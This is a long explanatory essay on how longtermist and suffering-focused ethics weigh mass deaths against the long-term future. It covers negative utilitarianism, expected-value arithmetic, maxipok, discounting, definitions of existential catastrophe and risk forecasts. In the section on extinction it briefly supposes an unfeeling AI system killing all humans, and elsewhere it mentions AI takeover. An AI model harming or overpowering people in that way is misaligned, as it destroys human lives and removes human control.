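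If extreme suffering has lexical priority, we compare the paths on that first. A peaceful loss with no extreme suffering is then better than any collapse in which people burn or starve, however good the recovery. A more realistic peaceful loss would still include some agonising illnesses and accidents, so the comparison would depend on which path contains more agony over its whole length.

MacAskill's scale for F doesn't work for anyone who thinks, as Knutsson does, that an empty world is the best possible one. The scale runs from extinction to the best feasible future, so it works only if that future is better than extinction. On that view, if extinction left nobody behind to suffer, no future could be better, and both ends of the scale would have the same value.

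### Can death be bad if only suffering counts?

R. N. Smart's paper *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) was a reply to the philosopher Karl Popper, who had proposed aiming for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought using it would be plainly wicked. He added that, by the same reasoning, painless murder would benefit its victim, and even a stabbing might, since the toothache and illness ahead of a man usually outweigh a brief moment with a knife in his back.

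Knutsson and Vinding reply that death can be bad on suffering-focused views for several reasons. A person's death may lead to more suffering for people she would have helped. It may also frustrate her wish to go on living, or a basic interest in doing so, and this can count as a harm even if nothing is positively good for anyone. Those who accept positive well-being can also count the loss of the happiness she would have had.

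The first reason does not answer Smart, because his weapon leaves no one else to suffer. Someone who counts only experiences of suffering therefore has no objection to the outcome if the weapon works and nothing worse follows elsewhere. The other two reasons do supply an objection, but only by giving weight to something besides felt suffering. A suffering-focused theorist must do the same to make D greater than zero in the annihilation case.

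The philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson, as Knutsson and Vinding report, held that benefits to people whose lives would be acceptable anyway cannot outweigh the wrong of either killing someone or causing unbearable suffering. The inhabitants of a peaceful loss are content, so this principle would forbid causing a collapse to give them something magnificent instead, even if everyone killed died painlessly.

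### Could enough happiness make up for it?

Smart said the ruler acts wickedly because many of the lives destroyed would have contained happiness. The philosopher Thomas Hurka makes a similar point with a choice between creating nothing and creating a world where billions are ecstatic and one person briefly has a toothache. A negative utilitarian has to choose to create nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, says that mainstream philosophers treat the theory as a non-starter, though Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord's essay makes strong claims without the necessary caveats.

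The toothache is a good objection to strong negative utilitarianism, but not to lexical priority for extreme suffering, because a toothache is not extreme. Crisp asks us to consider an hour of torture by electric shock, with its terror and humiliation as well as the pain. He thinks it is as reasonable to hold that no amount of happiness could counterbalance that hour as to hold that some amount could. He concludes only that it is not unreasonable to think the asteroid's impact would be good overall.

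The usual objection to the view that some suffering is too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh is that it requires a threshold. In a series of hours of pain running from a hangnail to torture, each very slightly worse than the one before, a tiny increase must at some point take us from pain that enough happiness could outweigh to pain that no amount could. Crisp replies that we can know a smooth head is bald without knowing how many hairs make the difference. This is a fair point about clear cases, but it doesn't make the threshold easier to believe. Little depends on whether a man with one more hair counts as bald, whereas here a tiny increase in pain would determine whether any amount of happiness could outweigh it.

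Crisp argues more persuasively that most of us are badly placed to judge. Few people have been tortured, and even those who have known terrible pain may be unable to recall it. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a uterine tumour, reported that a few hours after the pain passed, she could no more imagine it than a healthy person could. People in agony are hardly impartial judges either, but someone who has never felt anything like it should be cautious about saying how much happiness would make up for it.

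Victims' own judgements don't settle the question. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Magnus Vinding considers a person whose suffering is so unbearable that they judge no happiness could outweigh it. He notes that we can also imagine someone in such bliss that they judge it could outweigh any suffering. These two judgements cannot both be right. Vinding thinks one can reasonably doubt that such bliss exists, while Crisp allows that an optimist who believes in it may be no less reasonable than a pessimist.

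Lexical priority is less decisive for comparing transitions than it first appears. A collapse that killed 7 billion people would surely contain many hours of agony as bad as Crisp's. So would a smooth transition with a million deaths, and so does an ordinary year. If nothing can compensate for a single such hour, none of these paths is good overall. But they contain different amounts of agony, so a violent collapse followed by a humane civilisation might be less bad than a gentle transition to a cruel one.

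### Violent and moderate paths to extinction

Most pro-extinctionists reject violent means. For those who care about suffering, one reason is that killing people usually causes a great deal of it. An attempt to kill everyone might also fail, leaving survivors to live through a collapse. Even if it succeeded, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them, and intelligent life might evolve again and treat others worse than we do. These reasons would not apply to a weapon that was certain to end all suffering everywhere.

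Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, gives a reason that would still apply. In his version of negative utilitarianism, there are two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life, and frustrating one is as bad as frustrating the other. He thinks it would be rational, but not a duty, for humanity to choose extinction unanimously. If humanity prefers to continue, he thinks nobody may press a "Big Red Button" that makes it disappear, because people can accept their own suffering. But much of the suffering will fall on people who are not yet born and have not accepted it. Häyry himself uses this point to argue against a right to have children.

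Knutsson asks what someone may do who believes extinction would be less bad than continued existence, or who thinks other things matter more than preventing it. He considers only moderate acts, setting aside killing everyone, forced sterilisation and sabotage. Such a person might argue in print that governments should spend less on colonising space and more on preventing violence, or advise on a biotechnology that could relieve illness but carries some risk of extinction. He argues that these are ordinary activities, that we let people with all sorts of values do them, and that holding this view of extinction doesn't make them wrong. He accepts that someone employed to watch for asteroids must not let one through, but sees nothing wrong with someone with this view taking the job and doing it properly.

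This is a defence of taking part in public decisions, but it leaves open which decisions would be right. In Knutsson's example of a country under attack, someone who gives enormous weight to preventing extinction might be reluctant to help the country, and might tolerate war crimes there, for fear that the conflict would escalate until it killed everyone. Someone who counts extinction only as a harm to people already alive might accept more of that risk to stop the atrocities.

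## Why do longtermists say the future outweighs deaths on the way?

Anyone who would tolerate war crimes to lower the risk of extinction must think extinction vastly worse than the crimes. The usual longtermist reason is the number of people who could live in the future. If it is large enough, even 7 billion deaths are a small part of what is at stake. In its simplest form the argument has four premises:

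1. A good life counts for the same whenever someone lives it, and whether or not that person exists yet.
2. Vastly more people could live in the future than are alive today.
3. What people do now can change whether those lives happen, or how well they go.
4. Value adds up, so two equally good lives are worth twice as much as one.

MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) defend the claim about timing in *The moral case for long-term thinking*. The claim about people who do not exist yet is more controversial because it assumes something like the total view.

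Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, because they give some weight to the possibility that humanity settles other star systems or creates conscious computers. High possibilities affect an average far more than low ones do. Suppose someone expects 10 billion people a century for a million years. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us would only halve the expected number, but a 1% chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years would multiply it by about a hundred.

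The premise about influence needs defence, because the effects of most actions become unpredictable long before a thousand years have passed. Greaves and MacAskill respond by pointing to *persistent states*, conditions that the world tends to stay in for a very long time. Extinction is the clearest example, and peaceful loss is another. They estimate that NASA's search for large asteroids reduced the risk of extinction by 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 spent. Even if only 10¹⁴ people are still to come, that saves 0.05 lives in expectation per $100, twice what the same money achieves through malaria nets. Further searching would save far fewer, about 0.00003 lives per $100 on the same assumption, because NASA has already found most of the dangerous asteroids. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) rest the standard argument mainly on dangers from new technology, such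 as engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence, which they consider much more likely to end humanity's future.

### Delay, risk and maxipok

The best-known numbers for this argument come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The paper estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. If computers can run conscious minds, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives per second.

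Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Suppose a civilisation spread across the stars would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that value, the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the risk of losing all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he judged a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk to be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, the delay from a collapse that set civilisation back a thousand years would lose no more value than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point of extra risk.

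In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom also estimated how many future lives there could be if humanity never leaves Earth. If a billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, and each lives a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. On that estimate, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. If computers can be conscious, he thought there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

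Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called *maxipok*: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, contrasts this kind of aim with minimising expected deaths. Like a ranking by F alone, maxipok gives no reason to prefer the smooth transition to a collapse with certain recovery. Bostrom did not intend the rule to cover everything, and said there were clearly moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe.

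Following maxipok can also reduce expected long-term value. Suppose the choice is between peaceful loss for certain and a collapse with a 5% chance of recovery. Only the collapse offers any chance of an OK outcome, so someone following maxipok would choose it, although its expected F is 5, compared with 10 for peaceful loss. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives another example, in which a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse for ever. Expected F would fall from 99 to 95, yet someone following maxipok would choose the government. The rule works well only if nearly all likely futures are either very good or close to worthless.

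### What 7 billion deaths cost in points

Total utilitarians can skip the rule of thumb and compare the lives directly. If F = 100 stands for 10¹⁶ good lives, one point is 10¹⁴ lives. Counting each of the 7 billion deaths in the collapse as the loss of a whole life gives a total loss of 0.00007 points, compared with 90 for peaceful loss. Even this overstates the loss from the deaths, since most victims will have lived part of their lives already.

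Seven billion deaths are then as bad as a seven-in-ten-million chance of losing the best feasible future to extinction.

Now let F = 100 stand for only 80 billion lives, ten times the present population. One point is 800 million lives, and the same deaths cost 8.75 points. If survivors are certain to recover, the collapse still comes out far ahead of peaceful loss, by 91.25 to 10. If their chance is 15%, the collapse is worth 6.25 and peaceful loss is better. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a 15% chance would have been plenty. The size of the future therefore decides some of these comparisons, and with fewer than about 7.8 billion future lives peaceful loss would win even against certain recovery. (All this leaves out the suffering, S, which would need a conversion of its own.)

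### How large a future should we expect?

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. He first objects that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is larger than it sounds, because it refers to the risk over the entire billion years. To have even one chance in 100 million of surviving that long, humanity must keep the risk of extinction to about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, and people alive today have little control over the risks of the distant future.

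Bostrom's 10¹⁶ also assumes that nothing else kills humanity in the meantime. If each century has a 20% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving one century is 0.8, two centuries 0.64, and so on. With a billion people per century, the expected number of future lives is then 4 billion, which is fewer than the collapse kills. If the risk is 1%, the expected number is about 100 billion.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that estimates like Bostrom's depend on how many people Earth could support, whereas demographers ask how many there are likely to be. Fertility has fallen below replacement in most rich countries and is falling elsewhere. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

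| Assumption about the future | Expected lives | Cost of 7 billion deaths, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Some chance of space settlement and conscious computers | 10²⁴ | Less than a trillionth |
| One billion people a century for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 0.00007 |
| Ten billion a century for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 0.007 |
| Ten billion a century, 1% extinction risk each century | About 10¹² | 0.7 |
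| Ten billion a century, 20% extinction risk each century | 40 billion | 17.5 |
| Fertility settles at 1.66 | 20 to 30 billion | 23 to 35 |

*F = 100 stands for the expected number of lives in each row.*

The rows with a continuing risk show what to expect beforehand. If humanity survives despite that risk and 10¹⁶ people do live, the deaths will still have been a tiny fraction of the total. Thorstad's objections count against accepting deaths now in the hope of a vast future, but they don't change how completed histories rank.

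Risks in later centuries matter a great deal for decisions, as a simple model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* illustrates. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. Suppose an action reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. Surviving the century brings v plus the expected value of all later centuries, which comes to v/r. The action raises the chance of surviving by fr, so it is worth fr × v/r, or fv. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one extra century of human life, however long the universe lasts. If ten billion people live in each century, halving the risk is worth 5 billion lives, too few to outweigh 7 billion deaths. If there were 10¹⁶ lives to come and no later risks, halving a 20% risk would save 10¹⁵ lives in expectation, more than a hundred thousand times those 7 billion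 deaths.

The obvious reply is that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which existential risk will fall and stay low. Thorstad agrees that this could restore the enormous estimates of the value of reducing risk. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. But if the perils last fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. He compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who should do a great deal to survive it, with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year and would do better to enjoy the time left.

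Bostrom gives some reasons to expect the risk to fall eventually. Settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth, and an advanced civilisation would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. Thorstad doubts that the fall will come soon enough or go far enough. New technologies created the present danger, and future ones may be more powerful. He calculates that greater unity among nations would make countries care at most about twenty times as much about the risk, which would not reduce it nearly enough. He does not try to answer the suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, though many longtermists would consider this the most important reason to expect the risk to fall.

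Longtermists need not be confident that the risk will fall. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper points out that a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years, with ten billion people per century, already gives 10¹⁴ expected lives. This is a good reply to anyone who is certain that the risk will stay at 20% per century for ever. But it means the case that the future outweighs billions of deaths depends on a possibility that is 99.9% likely not to happen.

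### Would the future be good?

The larger the future, the more its average quality matters. Suppose there is a 49% chance that 10¹⁶ people will have the best feasible lives, and a 51% chance that their lives will be as bad as those are good. Expected F is then −2. Those two points still outweigh the 7 billion deaths by a factor of nearly 30,000, but they now count against survival.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can try to improve a future that will exist anyway, for instance by making sure that superintelligent AI has decent goals. That would be worth doing even if humanity's survival were bad on balance. On this argument, the far future still matters, but it doesn't follow that recovering from a collapse would be good, because recovery creates a future that would not otherwise exist.

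It is also unclear whether anyone can tell which actions would help the far future. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit it. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, with no idea that science would matter so much. Greaves and MacAskill think we can allow for considerations we have missed without abandoning expected value, and that safety research is more likely to help than to backfire. Thorstad is less reassured, because he suspects that if calculations of existential risk left out three important factors, they leave out others too.

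### What if value has a ceiling?

On a *bounded* view, extra well-being always makes the world better, but the total value can never pass a certain limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, free, happy and at peace. Hardly anyone would swap it for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. A bounded view is appealing because it can reject this swap, whereas the total view favors it if the better future contains more than a thousand times as much well-being.

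A ceiling on the value of total well-being makes the 7 billion deaths in a collapse matter even less, because near the ceiling a few billion lives hardly change the total value. Suppose that a trillion good lives come close to the limit, that peaceful loss contains 10¹⁵ lives and that the recovered world contains 10¹⁶. More well-being is still better, so collapse with certain recovery still beats peaceful loss, but only slightly. The ceiling does make a risky recovery less attractive. If recovery has only a 50% chance, the collapse offers half the maximum value on average, while peaceful loss offers nearly all of it for certain. To give the deaths much weight in themselves, a theory would have to put a ceiling on the benefits of a large future without applying it to the deaths.

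*Beyond Existential Risk* describes other problems with bounded views. How much good an action does would depend on how well ancient Egyptians lived and whether there are happy aliens, because both affect how close the universe already is to the ceiling. A matching floor on how bad things can be is also hard to believe in, because a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. But with a ceiling and no floor, a hell spread across the 10²² reachable star systems would be so much worse than utopia is good that even a minute chance of it would make survival bad in expectation.

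### Discounting the future and ignoring tiny chances

Someone could reject the claim that timing doesn't matter and give later lives less weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. If 100 million people are born every year for ever, their discounted lives total only about 10 billion, and the 7 billion deaths in the collapse equal 70% of that total. Bostrom's conclusion holds only at minute discount rates, though he thought it could withstand some discounting. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate would defeat their argument.

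Longtermists answer that moral philosophers almost unanimously reject discounting well-being merely because it comes later. Many economists agree, though in one survey of specialists only 38% endorsed a zero rate. The philosophers have the stronger case, because a child who dies of thirst in a thousand years suffers no less than one who dies today. Greaves and MacAskill allow that we might owe something extra to our contemporaries, as we do to our families, but doubt that this could justify a discount steep enough to matter here.

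Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about tiny probabilities. Suppose one option saves a thousand people for certain and another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one. A theory is *fanatical* if it always prefers such gambles when the possible benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for strong longtermism to fail.

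Rejecting fanaticism also has unwelcome consequences. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas construct a series of gambles that starts with a certain, fairly large benefit and ends with a minute chance of a gigantic one. At each step the chance of winning drops very slightly and the prize grows enormously. Anyone who accepts every step ends up with the fanatical gamble, unless they give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. To refuse a step, they must say that no increase in the prize could make up for a trivial drop in the odds.

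Greaves and MacAskill add that the probabilities need not be so small. They think a billion dollars of well-chosen spending could have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe from AI, and sensible people wear cycle helmets against risks of one in a million. But wearing a helmet is a very small sacrifice. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, a chance of less than one in a hundred trillion of securing it outweighs 7 billion certain deaths. Someone who wears a helmet can reasonably find that conclusion incredible.

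### Small by comparison

None of this implies that the deaths are unimportant, just as strong longtermism does not imply that near-term benefits are small. A woman killed in the collapse loses the same forty years whether 10 billion people come after her or 10²⁴. The deaths look tiny in points only because the same scale also has to measure everything else. If two paths lead to equally good futures, a total utilitarian should prefer the one with fewer deaths, and the strength of that preference should not depend on how large those futures are.

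The standard argument is also narrower than critics sometimes suppose. Greaves and Tarsney take it to show where additional money and talent would do the most good now. They point out that the argument could hold even if, once the world spent 2% of its income on reducing these risks, further money would do more good if spent on present problems. They also say that the argument does not settle what is permissible, which is the question raised by the charge that such reasoning licenses atrocities.

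Still, on the total view, a comparatively small difference may rarely determine which option is better. Bostrom suggests that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change existential risk, for better or worse, by enough to matter more than the lives themselves. The same would apply to a billion deaths, which might leave survivors more cautious, more desperate, or permanently fewer in number. Good evidence about the direction of that effect could settle the matter on its own. If we have no such evidence, the possible effects in each direction roughly cancel out in expectation, and the billion deaths count in full.

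## Do definitions of existential catastrophe count deaths?

If a billion deaths matter mostly through their effect on existential risk, as Bostrom suggests, their importance depends largely on which events count as existential catastrophes. Philosophers have defined the term by extinction, by lost potential and by lost expected value. None of these definitions requires anyone to die early, and under all of them an event could kill billions of people without being an existential catastrophe.

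### Extinction

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start with the simplest definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Under this definition, a collapse that kills 7 billion people counts only if the remaining billion die out too.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, refines this to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. She specifies premature extinction because humanity is bound to die out eventually, and "humanity" again includes successors of other species. With "humanity" understood this broadly, even killing every human being might not qualify. If an AI system without feelings killed all 8 billion of us and then created huge numbers of beings with very good lives, Greaves thinks that need not be an existential catastrophe.

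Both papers argue that extinction is too narrow a definition of existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, makes rebellion impossible through mass surveillance, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and nobody survives. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, but they think the worst of the damage came when the regime took power.

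### Lost potential

Bostrom's definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and also "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He distinguishes four classes using the idea of *technological maturity*, roughly the point at which productivity and control over nature come close to the highest achievable level. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, it survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because it never recovers from a collapse. In *flawed realisation*, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed. In *subsequent ruination*, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them permanently.

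A collapse belongs to none of these classes if the survivors rebuild, reach technological maturity and do well afterwards. A peaceful loss of long-term potential is either stagnation or flawed realisation, depending on how far technology has advanced.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortens the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers extinction without mentioning it separately, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. His three types of existential catastrophe are extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. The contented version of peaceful loss doesn't fit neatly into this list, because it destroys 90% of what was possible but few of its inhabitants would call it terrible.

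The meaning of "potential" is not obvious. Greaves first considers defining it as the best future that is still possible, and tests this on a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future remains possible, so no potential has been lost under this definition, yet the takeover seems like the sort of event that "existential catastrophe" should cover. The same would apply to a collapse whose survivors had a 1% chance of rebuilding. Greaves also considers defining potential as the value we could expect if humanity behaved as well as possible from now on, but rejects this because many of the feared catastrophes, including permanent dictatorship, happen because people behave badly. She concludes that the most sensible reading of "potential" is expected value.

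### Lost value, actual and expected

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Greaves makes the fraction precise. Let B be expected value without the event, C expected value with it, and X expected value if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. The event qualifies if

(B − C) / (B − X) > α

where α is a large fraction. She suggests 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable.

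Setting deaths aside for now, suppose a collapse has a 40% chance of recovery. If B is 100 and X is 0, then C is 40 and the loss is 60%, which is enough for an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. If the survivors do rebuild, the collapse was never an existential catastrophe on a definition by value *actually* lost. By *expected* value it was one, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly raises expected value. If the survivors instead dwindled to 10,000 and a disease killed them, that would be a second existential catastrophe because it would destroy all the remaining expected value, even though it would kill only 10,000 people and the first would have killed 7 billion.

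Defining existential catastrophe by lost expected value also gives different results from Bostrom's definition, which, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out, compares us with the most optimistic future we could reach. Suppose the best feasible future has a value of F = 100, but humanity could initially expect only F = 15. Settling permanently at 10 would then lose only a third of expected value, but 90% of the value of the best feasible future.

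Deaths count in Greaves's formula because they lower C. Suppose recovery is certain, each death counts as the loss of one life, and N people will be born in the future. Painless extinction then loses 8 billion lives plus N, and the collapse loses 7 billion. The collapse passes the 50% test only if N is below 6 billion. It can never pass the 90% test on deaths alone, because even if N is zero, it loses only 7 billion of 8 billion lives, or 87.5%.

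So the result depends on what one counts as "value", which Cotton-Barratt and Ord take to be whatever we care about. When the definition appeared online, a commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* objected that this made it depend entirely on a vague word. The reply was that value is deliberately subjective. An equivalence theorist can therefore leave N out, and then a collapse with certain recovery does qualify at 50%. Greaves accepts that people who don't think extinction is enormously bad would probably want a different benchmark.

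Greaves uses probabilities that reflect how an event would causally change the world's prospects, not how learning of it would change our estimate of them. She imagines a dictatorship that AI technology has secretly made permanent, while most people still hope to overthrow it. If they discover the truth, they will sharply lower their estimate of the future's value, but the discovery itself will not have made the future worse.

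### Why not count only the harm within the event?

Helping someone across the road slightly changes who meets whom, and so who is later born. If one of those people founded a permanent world dictatorship, the help would have led to an enormous loss of value. Greaves finds it arguably a little strange that the help would then be an existential catastrophe under the definition based on actual loss.

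This could be avoided with an *intrinsicality requirement*, under which only harm within an event can make that event a catastrophe. The 2004 Boxing Day tsunami meets this requirement because we naturally count the deaths as part of the tsunami. Helping a pedestrian does not, because the harm comes a century later.

This requirement would make deaths central again. A nuclear war involves billions of deaths, while the event that starts a peaceful loss, such as a bloodless coup, may involve hardly any harm. Greaves rejects the requirement because most of the harm in the standard examples is spread across the whole future, so it would exclude the events people introduced the term to discuss. She doubts that it works even for ordinary disasters, since the damage COVID-19 did to schooling and the economy over several years is arguably part of how bad the pandemic was. For the road-crossing case,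 she prefers to use expected value, since nobody could have foreseen the dictator.

Her argument about how to use the term is convincing, but it gives no reason to think the harm within an event is unimportant. She says herself that this harm would be large by any normal standard.

Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be *permanent*, which excludes some harms during a transition, however large. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all living in unrelieved torture. By 2200 they and the sadist are dead and life has returned to normal. If there are enough victims, expected value falls as far as it would in extinction. But the future after 2200 is as good as ever, so on one natural reading the loss is not permanent and the event does not qualify. Greaves thinks such cases are too unrealistic to matter for the definition. That is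 fair for the sadist case, but someone who gives suffering very great weight might think an ordinary collapse also causes an enormous but temporary loss.

### Thresholds that count deaths

Outside this literature, "catastrophe" usually suggests many deaths close together. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a train accident at Kaprun, Austria, that killed 155 people. The regional governor called it a catastrophe, but few people would use that word for the much larger number of deaths on Austrian roads in a year.

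Stefánsson discusses a definition from the decision theorist Ralph Keeney under which, if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with more deaths at once is more catastrophic. A 1-in-7,000 chance of 7 billion deaths would therefore count as more catastrophic than a million certain deaths. The jurist Richard Posner instead requires harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before, so a peaceful, gradual loss over decades would not qualify.

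Bostrom and Milan Ćirković gave a loose range for what counts as a *global* catastrophe. According to Arepo's *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (2022), they considered 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage too little, and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion enough. The million deaths in the smooth transition fall between these thresholds. Arepo notes that COVID-19 probably passed both upper figures, but is still unsure whether longtermists treat it as a global catastrophe. A fixed sum of money also becomes a smaller share of the economy as the economy grows.

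Forecasters need more precise definitions. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with good records on short-term questions, about dangers up to 2100. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the organisers, the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe would require more than 800 million deaths in that period, so a famine that killed 700 million would not count.

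The threshold for extinction is a number of survivors by a set date, not a number of deaths. If births stopped everywhere today, the youngest people would be in their seventies in 2100, and far more than 5,000 people would still be alive. A forecaster who was certain that humanity would die out this way could therefore correctly answer that extinction by 2100 was very unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In these forecasts, now four years old, both groups thought catastrophe much more likely than extinction. Whether a catastrophe short of extinction would be existential depends on what the survivors manage to do. The superforecasters' 1% isn't directly comparable to Ord's estimate of about one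 in six for existential catastrophe by 2120 because, as Hadshar points out, Ord's definition is strictly broader and his estimate covers twenty more years.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion hardly changed the views of either group of forecasters. A follow-up on AI brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly. In the follow-up, existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A takeover that left people alive and the economy growing would not count. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group ended with a median forecast of 20% for such a catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%.

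When the question covered the next thousand years and also included very low well-being and major declines in population, the medians were 40% and 30%. Some of the dispute may therefore have been about which bad outcomes to include. But the much longer period must explain part of the change, because the sceptics expected AI to overtake humans centuries later than the worried group did.

| Case | Premature extinction | Potential destroyed | Over half of expected value lost | 10 million deaths | Over 10% die in five years |
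|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth transition | No | No | No | No | No |
| Collapse with recovery | Only if survivors die out | Only if they never rebuild | If recovery is less than 50% likely | Yes | Yes |
| Peaceful loss | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Violent extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Childless extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

*Humanity could expect F = 100 beforehand. The third column of answers ignores the deaths themselves, and the last two count only transition deaths, all within five years.*

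If recovery is certain, the collapse and childless extinction get opposite answers in every column. A war that kills 7 billion people is then a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A takeover can be an existential catastrophe even if it kills no one.

### Does the vocabulary hide mass death?

Arepo, a longtermist, complains that the usual terms build in assumptions. Writers use "recovery" for anything from restoring industry to regaining a space programme that could settle other planets. A society that managed the first might never manage the second, and it might collapse again, perhaps many times. Saying that humanity "recovers" from a global catastrophe can therefore make the hardest part sound settled. The term "existential catastrophe" can also apply to a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies, even though nobody in it would have to see that as a catastrophe.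 *Democratising Risk* goes further and recommends studying extinction and catastrophe separately from their ethics, because abstract definitions can conceal moral and empirical assumptions.

A simpler moral complaint is that saying a war that killed 7 billion people was not an existential catastrophe sounds like saying it was not very bad. One reply is that a definition sets a category and does not rank all harms. Doctors can say that losing both legs is not a terminal condition without implying that it is minor.

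The reply works well for extinction, because that term only describes what happens. It works less well for lost expected value, because that category sets a threshold of badness. Without the permanence condition, saying that peaceful loss meets the definition and the collapse doesn't implies that the collapse is less bad. That may be true, but showing it requires a view about the value of future lives. The reply is sounder with the permanence condition, because the sadist's victims could then suffer enough to outweigh a peaceful loss without making the event existential.

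Even a harmless category can cause trouble when people use it to make decisions, as they do when they follow maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb. Arepo thinks longtermists have come to treat maxipok as something closer to a principle, without anyone rigorously defending the change.

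## Does the balance change if only people now alive count?

Someone who follows maxipok would put off building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, for as long as waiting kept making existential catastrophe less likely. But during the delay, about 170,000 people would die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could have saved most of them.

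On the total view, deaths during the transition hardly count against a delay that makes a vast future safer, and people born later can make up for the lost years. On a person-affecting view, later lives cannot make up for the loss when someone dies a year before the cure arrives and misses what might have been centuries of healthy life.

Delaying superintelligence adds no deaths during the transition when measured against today's death rates, but it adds nearly 62 million a year when measured against a world where superintelligence arrived sooner and worked as hoped. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the second comparison and asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting to avoid the delay. He had earlier held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth more than 10 million years of delay. He has not renounced that view, but in this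 paper he sets future generations aside to see what follows for people who already exist.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

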